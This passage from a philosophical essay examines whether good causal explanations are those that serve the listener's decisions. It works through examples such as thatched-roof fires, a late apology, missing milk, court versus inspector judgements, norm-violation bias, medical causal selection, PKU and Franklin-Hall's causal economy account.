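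The reversal doesn't matter to people who only want to prevent fires, since removing either factor would work. But how common droughts are still affects whether prevention is worth the cost. Suppose the neighbour has a thatched roof, a fire would cost him 12, and a new roof costs 5. If he looks only one summer ahead, keeping the thatch has an expected cost of 9.6 in the dry district and 1.2 in the wet one. He should therefore replace the roof in the dry district but not in the wet one, although he has heard the same true explanation in both.

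Sometimes the stable cause remains the best target for prevention however the frequencies change. In Woodward's example, malnutrition kills in combination with any of many infections. When each of ten infections affected 10% of people, malnutrition scored higher in the manipulation game than any one infection. If each affects only 1%, a particular infection scores higher, by 0.27 to 0.10, but only because the game counts deaths that someone could cause as well as deaths that someone could prevent. With 30% of people malnourished, ending malnutrition would save about 29 lives per thousand people, and eliminating one infection would save about 3. So a doctor who wants to save lives can give the advice "treat malnutrition" at either infection rate, while a speaker who relied on the game's scores would have to change her explanation.

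### Whose circumstances should the speaker consider?

Speakers usually know more about the place where an event happened than about the place where the listener will use the explanation. Suppose a man from the wet district visits the dry one and asks why a house burned. If the speaker uses the dry district's frequencies, she will cite the thatch. If he then targets thatch at home, he will score 0.1, whereas he would have scored 0.2 if she had cited the drought. She should therefore use the frequencies from his district, if she knows them.

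If she thinks he is equally likely to come from either district, citing the thatch gives him an expected score of 0.45 and citing the drought gives him 0.2. If she instead says that a fire needs both, and he knows how common thatch and droughts are at home, he could choose thatch in the dry district and drought in the wet one, for an expected score of 0.5. That is only 0.05 better than citing the thatch alone, so a speaker in a hurry might reasonably leave out the drought.

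Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, distinguish two merits that philosophers have grouped together as stability. A causal generalisation has breadth if it holds in many circumstances, and it offers guidance if it helps people tell where it will hold. "Thatched roofs cause house fires in a drought" offers more guidance than "thatched roofs cause house fires", even though it applies to no more houses, because someone from the wet district can see that it will seldom apply to him.

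What the visitor needs from an explanation depends on his decision. If he is choosing a roof for a house in the dry district, the short answer about thatch is enough. If he sells roofs in several districts, he also needs to know about the drought, even though he can't end one, because it determines where his customers should avoid thatch.

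## What if the listener's decision is about the past?

The neighbour with the thatched roof asks about one fire because he wants to prevent another. People also ask why something happened so they can decide how to respond, for example by apologising or blaming someone. Harding and colleagues call such decision problems backward-looking, because the best choice depends on what caused a particular past event. In a forward-looking problem like the neighbour's, the past event matters only as evidence of a type-level relation that will still hold later.

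### An apology

In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross with him. Charlie is famously punctual, so Bob knows his own lateness is a cause. But he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he doesn't know whether that is also a cause. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross.

Bob will apologise for being late whatever she says. He has to decide whether to apologise for the birthday as well, which he would rather not mention if Charlie doesn't mind about it. These are his payoffs:

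| Bob apologises for | Lateness alone made Charlie cross | It took both |
|---|---|---|
| being late | +1 | −1 |
| both | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that Bob thinks the two possibilities equally likely, but lateness alone was the cause, and Alice has time to mention only one thing. She says "because you were late". Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, so he learns nothing from the literal meaning of her answer. But he can work out that if the birthday had mattered, she would have mentioned it so that he would know to apologise for both. He therefore apologises only for being late and scores 1. Without her answer he would have had to guess, scoring 0 on average, so the answer has a goodness of 1.

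Alice's answer fails Halpern and Pearl's requirement that an explanation tell the listener something new. Harding and colleagues' measure doesn't require this. It usually favours unfamiliar causes because they are more likely to improve a decision, but it can also favour a familiar one.

Harding and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, because Alice could easily say that Charlie is cross about both things. But Bob's inference doesn't need the time limit, because even if Alice could give the longer answer, she would never say only "because you were late" when the birthday mattered too. The inference does depend on Alice knowing about the birthday. If she doesn't, her not mentioning it is no evidence about Charlie, and Bob may leave out an apology he owes.

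Bob can no longer arrive on time or remember the birthday, so he can't change either cause of Charlie's bad mood. His apology acts on the mood itself, but he needs to know the causes to choose the right apology. A good explanation can therefore help with a decision without citing anything the listener could intervene on. Knowing that most people mind a forgotten birthday wouldn't be enough, because Bob needs to know whether Charlie minded this one.

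### The missing milk

In Harding and colleagues' other example, Bob comes home to find that someone has drunk some of his milk. The culprit must be Charlie, Dana or both, who all share a home with him. He asks Alice, a fourth flatmate who can't drink milk, why it has gone. He wants to confront whoever took it, with these payoffs:

| Bob confronts | Only Charlie took milk | Only Dana took milk | Both took milk |
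|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose Charlie and Dana both took some. Alice could truthfully say "because Charlie took some", but Bob would infer that Dana was innocent, just as he inferred that the birthday didn't matter. A new calculation from these payoffs, which assumes that the three possibilities are equally likely and that Bob always picks the act with the higher expected payoff, gives this answer a goodness of −1. It is worse than silence, because without an answer Bob would have confronted both. The full answer has a goodness of 0, since it leads him to do what he would have done anyway. When a listener is deciding whom to blame, a speaker who leaves out one culprit may lead the listener to think that person is innocent.

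Harding and colleagues point out that the short answer loses less if everyone knows that Dana usually takes Bob's food and Charlie rarely does. Suppose Dana takes milk on nine days out of ten and Charlie on one, independently. Before he asks, Bob thinks there is an 89% chance that Dana alone was responsible. After hearing "Because Charlie took some", he thinks there is a 90% chance that both were, so he confronts both.

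Here the helpful answer names Charlie, the rare culprit, although either flatmate alone would have used up the milk. In the manipulation game, the speaker should name the common cause in such a case. The answers differ because Bob already expects that Dana did it and only needs to find out whether Charlie did too.

### Is blame a way of preventing the next offence?

Harding and colleagues class the milk example as a backward-looking problem. But in their story Bob wants to talk to the culprits so that they will stop taking his milk. If that is his only goal, today's theft should matter to him only as evidence of who will take milk tomorrow. Suppose Dana, who takes it most days, was away today, and Charlie, who normally never touches it, gave some to a visitor. Talking to Dana would save Bob more milk, but according to the table he loses a point by confronting her, because she took none today.

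These payoffs can be defended on forward-looking grounds, because people respond to whether others treat them according to what they have done. If Bob told Dana off whether or not she had taken the milk, she would have no reason to leave it alone. So he may lose the least milk in the long run by confronting only those who took some. Each decision would then depend on the past, but his reason for deciding this way would be to reduce future losses. Roofs are different, because replacing the wrong one doesn't change how well the others burn.

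Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, describes two theories of responsibility that disagree about what justifies punishment. According to moral influence theories, such as that of the philosopher Moritz Schlick, punishment is a way of educating people, which should stop the wrongdoer from repeating the act and deter others from trying it. Retributivists such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong they did, and that it is good in itself for them to receive it.

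Fischer uses a case of two assassins to show where the theories differ. Suzy and Billy work for different clients, and neither knows about the other. They shoot at the same victim, but Suzy fires slightly earlier and her bullet kills him. If she hadn't fired, Billy's bullet would have killed him. Anyone who wants to prevent murders has as much reason to discourage Billy as to discourage Suzy. The defence of Bob's payoffs doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy either, since both chose to shoot and neither chose to be first.

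Moore thinks it does matter who was first. He argues that people feel guiltier when they have caused a harm than when they have tried and failed, and that they feel relief after a near miss. He thinks relief would be appropriate even for Billy, whose intended victim died, because Suzy caused the death. Other philosophers explain these feelings differently, and Fischer doesn't take sides.

So a listener needs to know whose bullet killed the victim if they agree with Moore, but not if they only want fewer murders. This suggests that we can test whether a decision is really about the past by asking whether the listener would still care who did it after learning who is likely to do it again. Whether a decision about blame passes this test depends on what the listener thinks blame is for.

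### Why would a planner want to know the actual cause?

In "Actual Causation: What's the Use?" (2017), Hitchcock tries to show that even the backward-looking notion of an actual cause helps people achieve their goals. He accepts that claims about actual causes can be in the future tense, such as the claim that a contagious face cancer will cause the extinction of the Tasmanian devil. But he thinks questions about actual causes arise most naturally after something has happened.

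In his main example, Suzy throws a stone and breaks a window, while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't, like Backup in the poison case. Her throw affects the window by two routes. It sends a stone through the glass, and it keeps Billy from throwing, which on its own would protect the window. These effects cancel, so the window would have broken whether or not she threw.

To identify her throw as the cause, we have to isolate its effect along the first route, which Hitchcock calls a path-specific effect. We hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown either. This is natural when we look back, because Billy in fact didn't throw. It would be strange to assume this in advance, when we know he will throw if Suzy doesn't.

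Path-specific effects are no use to someone with a single choice to make. If Suzy only wants the window to break, and she knows Billy will throw, she has no reason to care whether she throws. Hitchcock argues that these effects become useful in plans with several steps. Suppose Chris wants to save the window. Stopping Suzy won't save it unless he also stops Billy, so he has to ask what stopping her would do if Billy were not going to throw, which is the same question used to identify her throw as the cause.

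Hitchcock also describes a city council that wants more people to cycle and fewer to suffer head injuries, and is considering a law that would make helmets compulsory. Helmets protect people's heads, but they may also lead to more accidents, perhaps because drivers pass more closely or because cyclists hear less. The law might also put people off cycling, which would reduce injuries in a way the council doesn't want. On its own, the law could increase head injuries. But the council could combine it with discounts on helmets, an advertising campaign to make them look less silly, or new cycle lanes. To choose a good combination, it needs to know what effect the law would have by each route.

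The helmet example is a convincing case for studying causal routes, but nobody in it asks what caused a past event. Fischer raises a related objection to the example with the stones. In Fischer's version, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Billy's arrives just after Suzy's has shattered it. Someone who wanted to save the bottle would have had to stop both children, and the same would be true if Billy had thrown first. So it is useful to know that each child was a threat, but knowing that Suzy's stone broke the bottle adds nothing to the plan.

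Fischer concludes that a notion of actual causation designed for choosing interventions might treat Suzy and Billy alike, while one designed for assigning responsibility might have to distinguish them. People may therefore need more than one notion of actual causation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, had already described actual causation as a specialised notion that people use to attribute responsibility after the fact, especially in morals and law. On that description, actual causation doesn't need to serve a forward-looking purpose.

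This matters for the idea that people single out causes to find the best targets for intervention. Woodward points out that people who identify an actual cause usually reason backwards from an effect, and calls it "an interesting question" how this fits with a concern for future interventions.

Hitchcock hints at an answer in an interview by Richard Marshall, *causation probability and philosophy*, where he compares a claim about the actual cause of an event to a consumer price index. The price of each good is an objective fact, but economists can combine the prices into one figure only by making assumptions about what people buy. Similarly, the causal structure behind an event is objective but complicated, and a claim about its actual cause is a simple summary that partly depends on norms. If so, there is no reason to expect one summary to serve every purpose. An index based on average shopping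 is of little use to a vegetarian when the price of beef goes up, and a planner and a judge may likewise need different summaries of the same event.

### A fire, a court and an inspector

One of Hitchcock's examples of an actual cause comes from a 1920 lawsuit. J. Anderson sued the Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie railway, claiming that sparks from an engine had started a fire that destroyed property on Anderson's land. Hitchcock points out that a claim like this also gives railway companies a reason to be careful about sparks in future. The same explanation could therefore help a court decide whether the company should pay and a safety inspector decide whether engines should have spark guards.

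Changing the facts shows that the court and the inspector need to know different things. The table gives one possible version of the fire and two variations, on the assumption that a company has to pay for any fire its sparks cause and that guards are worth their price only if sparks are likely to start more fires.

| What happened | Should the company pay? | Should engines have guards? |
|---|---|---|
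| Sparks started the fire, as they often do | yes | yes |
| Lightning burned everything just before the sparks would have | no | yes |
| Sparks started the fire through a freak accident that won't happen again | yes | no |

In the top row, "because of the sparks" is a good answer for both listeners. In the middle row, the true explanation is the lightning. That is all the court needs to know, but the inspector would learn more from hearing about the sparks, even though they caused nothing. In the bottom row, "because of the sparks" is true and is what the court needs to know, but it could lead the inspector to order unnecessary guards.

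Real accident investigators have a job like the inspector's. Air crash investigators, for example, work to prevent further crashes rather than to assign blame. If people cite the causes that their listeners' decisions depend on, crash investigators and a court trying someone for the same crash should emphasise different causes. The investigators might stress a confusing procedure that everyone followed correctly, while the court would concentrate on what the defendant did wrong.

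Researchers could test this by comparing investigators' reports with verdicts on the same accidents. Unlike participants in most experiments on causal selection, investigators and courts have real decisions to inform. A difference between reports and verdicts would still be hard to interpret, because a court considers only the charges before it and so may pass over a cause it would otherwise have thought important.

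Courts may also select causes in much the same way as ordinary speakers. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) discusses H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's argument that courts depend on distinctions from everyday causal judgement, including the one between factors that were merely necessary for a harm and those that count as its causes when a court assigns responsibility. If Hart and Honoré are right, the reliability of everyday judgements matters a great deal to courts.

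### Does the wish to blame distort explanations?

Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe Mark, who is rollerblading on a footpath. A cat jumps out and startles a pedestrian, Lauren, who steps into his way, and they collide. When researchers ask what caused the accident, people overwhelmingly name the cat. When people are also told that skating there is forbidden, they overwhelmingly name Mark.

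If people cite the cause that is best to act on, they name Mark because the rule-breaker is the one who should change, just as they named the professor who took a pen. Woodward thinks this would also explain why people say that plants died because the gardener didn't water them, and not because the Queen didn't, though either could have saved them. The rival view is that people want to blame the rule-breaker and exaggerate what he caused to justify the blame. In a 1992 paper by the psychologist Mark Alicke, a leading defender of this view, people seemed to regard a speeding driver who hit another car as more of a cause if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them.

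The philosopher Justin Sytsma replied to this result that people may think the driver with the cocaine is a worse driver, which would be relevant to his responsibility for the crash. Güver and Kneer therefore studied rules that have no bearing on the harm. Their examples are a rule that skaters must wear helmets, which protect only the skater, and a pointless rule against skating on the footpath in a grey shirt. In five experiments with 2,688 participants, people rated someone as more of a cause of the harm if that person had broken an irrelevant or silly rule. What the person wanted, knew or could have foreseen did not explain the effect, and Güver and Kneer conclude that a bias towards blame does.

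The helmet rule is a problem for the view that people are looking for the best intervention, because Mark would still have run into Lauren if he had worn a helmet. The grey-shirt rule is weaker evidence against that view. Mark could have obeyed it by changing his shirt, which would have made no difference, or by staying off the footpath, which would have prevented the collision. Someone who calls him the cause because he shouldn't have been there is therefore not obviously biased.

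Blame can't be the whole explanation, since norms affected people's judgements about the red and black wires too. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, tested whether norms also matter before an outcome has happened. They showed people videos in which two balls collide and a paddle may block one ball's path. They told participants either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it did. Each video stopped before the ball reached a goal, and participants chose what "will cause" it to get there. In the first of four experiments, the 275 participants chose the collision more often when it broke the rule, and the paddle more often when the paddle broke the rule. The effect was much smaller in one of the three videos, where people mostly chose the paddle under either rule. But in all three, the broken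 rule affected people's choices before there was an outcome to blame anyone for.

Norms could affect causal judgements in general, with blame adding to the effect when the story involves people. Güver and Kneer mention a finding by Kirfel and Phillips that fits this. People don't rate someone who unknowingly breaks a rule as more of a cause than someone who obeys it. People looking for someone to blame would let him off, but people looking for the best person to correct should still pick him, since he may only need to hear about the rule. Kirfel and Phillips themselves think that people don't see what he did as abnormal, and so don't imagine him acting otherwise.

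Some psychologists propose that the question is ambiguous. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can mean "did he bring it about?" or "should he answer for it?", and participants may choose the second meaning when a story mentions a broken rule. If so, they are not making a mistake, because their answer would help a listener who has to decide whether to hold Mark responsible, even if the council would need a different answer to decide whether to give skaters their own path.

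If Güver and Kneer are right about the bias, it is evidence against the claim that people tend to cite the cause that is best to act on. Usefulness could still be what makes an explanation good, but the bias would make it harder for Harding and colleagues to treat people's judgements as data that a theory of good explanation must fit. Güver and Kneer are particularly concerned about the law, where a juror who overestimates Mark's part in an accident because he wasn't wearing a helmet could make him pay for it, even though the cat would have caused it anyway.

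## Does the claim hold in science, and where nobody can act?

Doctors agree that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that a bacterium causes tuberculosis, although many other conditions have to hold before anyone falls ill. Mill thought that people choose among such conditions capriciously. Ross, in *Causal Control*, doubts that caprice could produce so much agreement, or so many treatments that work. Ross argues that medical researchers select causes based on the control over a disease that changing them would give, and divides the selection into three steps.

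In studying seasonal flu, researchers first decide what to explain, usually why people have the disease rather than not having it. They then keep only the factors that give some control over this contrast. A factor gives control if, in at least some circumstances, intervening on it alone would change whether people get flu or how likely they are to get it. The virus qualifies, and so does lack of sleep, which weakens the immune system. Oxygen doesn't, because removing a patient's oxygen would end the flu only by killing the patient, and researchers want to know what separates living people with flu from living people without it.

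Finally, researchers compare the kinds of control that the remaining factors give. Control is specific if most or all cases share the same cause, probable if changing the cause makes the outcome nearly certain, and stable if it works for people with different genes in different surroundings. The virus gives better control than sleep in all three respects. Every case of flu involves the virus, whereas many people who catch it have slept well. Keeping the virus out of someone's body prevents flu whatever their genes or surroundings, but sleeping well only lowers their risk.

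An explanation can cite a cause that nobody is able to change. Doctors attribute Huntington's disease to a mutation that they could not change in patients when Ross (2018) was writing. Researchers also don't always select a single cause. Ross's *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept* applies the same steps to how cells break down the sugar glucose into a simpler substance, pyruvate, through ten reactions that each make the raw material for the next. Biologists cite the whole sequence, much as an engineer might describe an assembly line. Someone who wants to control the line needs to know every point at which it could stop.

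Ross's argument supports the view that scientists tend to cite causes that would be good to act on. It gives less support to the idea that the listener matters, because Ross calls causal selection pragmatic only because it serves the practical goal of control, and denies that it varies with the audience. But doctors' agreement doesn't settle whether it varies, since doctors share a goal and would agree either way. Harding and colleagues leave science to future work, but suggest treating a scientific community as the listener.

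Ross's evidence also has a weakness that the paper partly acknowledges. Different combinations of causes seem to produce different cases of Parkinson's disease, and researchers respond either by looking for a cause shared by all cases or by proposing to split the disease into several. If they redraw categories until each has its own cause, we should expect the causes they select to be specific.

### Aims that follow the tools

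Ross holds that scientists' interests determine their aim, and the facts then determine which causes serve it. *Causal selection in context* (October 2025) argues that these steps can't be separated neatly, because scientists' aims depend on which causes they can already control or expect to control.

The paper's main case is genetics. In 2007 the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters argued that biologists have good reason to single out DNA, because many small changes in its sequence produce correspondingly specific changes in the RNA that cells copy from it. Waters thought this helped explain why so much research concerns genes. But other causes can give equally fine control. The ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea exposed tadpoles to gradually increasing danger from predators, and the tadpoles' body size changed in similarly small steps.

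Phenylketonuria, or PKU, presents the opposite problem. People with this inherited disorder can't break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and eating it can cause severe brain damage. How badly they are affected depends closely on how much phenylalanine they eat, and only loosely on which mutation they have. Doctors treat PKU mainly by restricting the patient's diet, yet biologists class it as a genetic disease.

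The 2025 paper's explanation is that geneticists developed tools for manipulating DNA, succeeded with them, and extended them to traits such as eye colour and body size. Scientists often choose questions that their methods can answer. Helen Longino found, for example, that researchers who study human behaviour mostly take up work by others who share their approach. Philosophers who look for the rules of causal selection in successful explanations may therefore have a biased sample that leaves out explanations nobody had the tools to find.

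Whether PKU is a counterexample to the claim that people cite the best cause to act on depends on who is acting. A doctor deciding what to feed a patient needs to hear about phenylalanine. Someone deciding who needs a low-phenylalanine diet has to know about the mutations that make phenylalanine dangerous, since nearly everyone eats it. The mutations also score higher in the manipulation game. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the mutations and everyone eats phenylalanine. The disorder requires both, so the mutations score 1 and eating phenylalanine scores 0.0001. A speaker with no interest in laboratory tools could therefore call PKU genetic, though the mutations score high almost entirely because they would make healthy people ill.

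Still, if scientists' aims depend on their tools, it is no great achievement for their explanations to suit their decisions. Harding and colleagues take the listener's decision as given, so they would have to rate genetic explanations highly in a laboratory that can alter only genes. Their measure cannot assess whether the laboratory should have asked a different question.

### Explaining what nobody can change

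Strevens would reject this approach. According to Potochnik, he holds that a set of causal facts explains a phenomenon, and that when people explain it to one another they are trying to convey some of those facts. On this view, the explanation of an exploding star would be just as good if nobody ever had a use for it.

Astronomers explain the deaths of stars, and palaeontologists explain the extinction of the dinosaurs by an asteroid impact. Nobody can change these events, but some of the explanations still bear on decisions. Anyone deciding whether to fund a search for dangerous asteroids should know what killed the dinosaurs. The early universe is a harder case for the claim, because it happened once and no one will ever need to prevent or repeat it.

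One reply, as with the moon and the tides, is that an intervention need only be possible in principle. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, suggests picturing an intervention in Woodward's sense as the hand of God changing a single variable. Such an intervention could have changed the density of the early universe, but the listener couldn't have made it, so this reply doesn't support the claim that explanations are good because they are useful.

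The philosopher John Campbell has suggested a stricter link, that the best explanations cite variables people can currently manipulate. Changing someone's behaviour by talking to them is much easier than adjusting their neurons, so his view would favour psychological explanations. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then depend on current technology, and that explanations in astrophysics seem to involve no such technology. The 2025 paper's account of genetics suggests that this dependence on technology is less far-fetched than it sounds, at least as a description of what scientists do.

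Potochnik replies to Strevens that science has audiences too. They are research programmes, whose members share questions and methods. Potochnik's example is the vampire bat. Bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for some of the bats that have not. Biologists could explain why bats share selectively, rather than not at all, by reciprocal altruism, because a bat that shares tonight is more likely to get help when it is close to starving. They could also explain it by how the habit passes between generations, through genes or learning. Both explanations concern the same behaviour and the same alternative to it, but which one biologists need depends on whether they are studying natural selection or inheritance.

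Potochnik argues that merging the two explanations would produce a worse one for both groups, because details about inheritance would wrongly suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on them. This seems too strong, since an author could say which part answers which question. Potochnik also predicts that scientists with different interests will go on producing separate explanations of the same thing. They do, but Strevens could explain this as a division of labour, with each group finding the part of the truth that its methods can reach.

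Even if Potochnik is right, the argument shows only that a good explanation depends on its audience, not that it depends on the audience's decisions. The biologists may only want to understand the bats. They do have to decide how to study them, such as whether to record which bats feed one another or to compare the offspring of bats that share food with the offspring of bats that don't. Cosmologists also have to decide what to observe next, but they want the observations mainly to explain the early universe. If one explanation is good because it leads to others, something must make those others good, and eventually that has to include the value of understanding for its own sake.

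### Does any interest count as a decision?

Harding and colleagues allow decision problems to be very abstract. They also consider a person who looks for an explanation without talking to anyone, and propose that she is trying to be able to answer the question for an imagined listener with goals like hers. But if she is merely curious, so is the imagined listener, and we still don't know what either of them is deciding.

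A defender of the claim could turn curiosity into a decision problem by rewarding the listener for being right. Suppose he has to guess which of the four rules for the house fire is true, and scores 1 if he guesses correctly. The table gives new calculations of how much better a listener does with each answer than without one, when a fire requires both thatch and drought. They assume that he knows the frequencies, which are those of the dry district, takes answers literally, and always picks the act that looks best to him. The roof decision is the version in which keeping a harmless roof is worth +4. In the moving decision, staying is worth +4 if only thatch matters and −1 otherwise, and moving is worth 0.

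| What he is deciding | "Because of the thatch" | "Because of the drought" | "Because of both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to replace his roof | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether to move to a wetter district | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Which variable to pick in the manipulation game | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Which rule to guess | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The thatch answer is better than, worse than or as good as the drought answer, depending on the row. A theorist who could choose the row after hearing people's judgements would never be wrong about these two answers.

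Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, makes this charge against theories that rely on an unstated factor to select causes. One target is Strevens, whose theory allows a question to take some conditions for granted. If we ask why a fruit fly has red eyes and take the temperature at which it grew for granted, the answer is a gene. If we take the gene for granted, the answer is the temperature. Franklin-Hall complains that theorists who neither state this factor nor explain how to find it can always fill it in to match what people say. Harding and colleagues objected to van Fraassen's undefined relevance relation for much the same reason, and the objection would also apply to a decision problem that anyone could fill in afterwards.

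Even then, their theory implies that a partial answer can't do better than the full one. The full answer leaves this listener certain of the true rule, so he picks the best act whatever the payoffs. But speakers also take the length of an answer into account, and a theorist who could also freely set how much length counts against each answer could explain a preference for any of them.

To keep the claim testable, its defenders need evidence of the listener's decision that is independent of the judgements they want to explain. They could use what he says he is planning, what he has already paid for, or what an experimenter has told him to do. For listeners whose plans are unknown, they need to choose a default in advance. The manipulation game is one such default, but it has already led to a wrong prediction about the two balls that the blockers stopped.

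The account needs a default for curious listeners too, and the last two rows of the table offer different ones. Mentioning the drought as well as the thatch adds nothing in the manipulation game but a great deal in the guessing game. Experimenters could ask people whose own roofs are not at risk which answer they find better. If they prefer the full answer even when it takes them more effort, the guessing game describes them better. But that game rewards only true beliefs, so Strevens could accept the result and say that curious people want as much of the explanation as they can take in.

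### Scarlet, red or anything that works

A speaker who has settled on a cause still has to decide how to describe it. If a car crashes on a bend, she could say it was going 50 miles an hour or that it was going faster than 30. Philosophers call this choosing a level of explanation, and they call the second answer higher-level because it gives less detail. Woodward hoped to justify higher-level explanations through proportionality, the requirement that different states of the cause, as described, match different states of the effect.

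Franklin-Hall's 2016 paper argues that this doesn't work, because interventionists allow almost anything that can vary to count as a variable. Its main example is the pigeon that pecks at anything red and has just pecked at a scarlet target. A full explanation also has to say what the cause is being contrasted with, and Franklin-Hall compares three:

| Cause cited | Contrast |
|---|---|
| A scarlet target | A cyan target |
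| A red target | A target of any other colour |
| A red target, or food, or a tickle under the chin, or an electrical stimulus to the cerebellum | None of these |

Woodward prefers to explain a pigeon's pecking by saying that it saw red, not scarlet. But the scarlet explanation is also proportional if the alternative is cyan, because the pigeon pecks when it sees scarlet and doesn't when it sees cyan. Interventionists could add that a good explanation should cover all the ways in which the effect might come about. Red then beats scarlet, but a long list of everything that could make the pigeon peck beats red. By this standard, an ecologist who wants to explain a shortage of rabbits should cite foxes or floods or hunters or rabbit flu or an earthquake that buried the warrens, instead of just a rise in the number of foxes.

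Preferring more stable relations only partly stops this. It favours red over the long list, because the link between red targets and pecking needs light and a working optic nerve, while the long list also needs the right conditions for food, tickling and electrical stimulation. But a theorist can write all the conditions into the cause, so that it covers every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. Nothing could then disrupt the relation, but the explanation would amount to saying that the pigeon pecked because the circumstances were ones in which it pecks.

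### The most stability for the least detail

In the 2015 paper, Franklin-Hall proposes her own solution, the causal economy account. An explanation's cost is its content, meaning the number of ways the world might have been that it rules out. Its delivery is how much more robust the cited cause makes the event. To measure delivery, we imagine many situations that differ slightly from the real one and count how often the event still happens. We then add the cited cause to every situation where it is missing and count again. The best explanation has the highest ratio of delivery to cost.

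A dropped cigarette is a good explanation of a forest fire, because the fire would rarely have started without it and would usually have started with it. Oxygen is a poor explanation because it would have been there anyway, but it becomes a good one in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out. When a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one, citing red also requires less information than citing scarlet, since it rules out less, and it makes the pecking just as certain.

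We can use the burnt house to compare this account with the manipulation game. To simplify, let the mixture of houses and summers in the dry district stand for the slightly different situations, and let an answer's penalty be the share of them it rules out.

| Structure | Cause | Gain in how often there is a fire | Share ruled out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Thatch | 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
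| Both required | Drought | 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Either enough | Thatch | 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Either enough | Drought | 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The ratios equal the scores in the manipulation game because, on these assumptions, each ratio reduces algebraically to the difference that the cause makes to the probability of the effect. Franklin-Hall instead measures cost over finely divided physical possibilities, so the match would not usually be exact. But it suggests that a theory without a listener can make much the same selections as Harding and colleagues' theory does when the speaker knows nothing about the listener's plans.

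Franklin-Hall's account also does well with some cases from biology. Biologists explain a mammal's sex by its chromosomes and a turtle's by the temperature of its egg, although genes and environment matter in both. In turtles, a slightly different position in the nest could have changed the temperature and therefore the sex. This is some evidence against the view that biologists cite whatever their tools can reach, since the success of genetics hasn't led them to explain a turtle's sex by its genes.

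The account leaves some room for practical interests. Suppose an angry driver speeds down a wet road and hits a barn. The complete explanation cites the anger, the speed and the wet road, because only the combination made the crash likely. Franklin-Hall accepts that people's interests determine which part of this explanation they give, so a policeman may mention only the speed and a psychologist only the anger.

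### Can the listener's decision settle the level?

In Harding and colleagues' version of the pigeon story, "red" was the best answer for the man who had to choose which colours of target to buy. Franklin-Hall's other two explanations serve him less well. If he hears that the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, he still doesn't know whether to buy crimson. If he hears the long list, he buys the same targets as he would after hearing "red", but he also has to listen to remarks about food and tickling, so "red" is the better answer. If he were also deciding whether to take a bag of seed on stage, the long list would be worth hearing. So when the decision is definite, the acts open to the listener determine how finely the speaker should describe the cause, which proportionality alone could not do.

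Language also affects the level. English has no single word for "scarlet or blue". Suppose the pigeon pecks at those two colours and the trainer finds the longer phrase too much trouble. She may say "because it is scarlet". Harding and colleagues point out that a listener who knows this can't conclude from the word "scarlet" that blue would fail.

However, Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker and the listener already share a set of variables, and that the listener is unsure only about how they are related. The man already thinks in terms of colours before he asks his question. They admit that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable that the listener had never considered, and they leave this for later work. Much of science consists of such cases. For example, someone who has never heard of viruses can't have a decision problem about them until somebody explains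 flu to him.

Another problem with the manipulation game is that it would reward the speaker for the emptiest explanation available when nobody knows what the listener is deciding. If the listener may choose any variable, his best choice is "whether the circumstances are ones in which the pigeon pecks". Changing that variable always changes whether the pigeon pecks, so it scores a perfect 1. The colour of the target scores less, because it makes no difference in the dark.

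Franklin-Hall faces the same problem, because the long list rules out even less than "red" does. The 2015 paper deals with it by requiring the cases that a cause covers to form a connected whole. We can pass from scarlet to crimson through other reds, but we can't pass from a red target to a tickled chin without leaving the list. Harding and colleagues could borrow this rule, though the level of an explanation would then depend partly on something other than the listener's decision. They could instead limit the game to variables that the listener knows how to change. That would remove the empty variable, but a person who asks why a star exploded would then have no variables to choose from.
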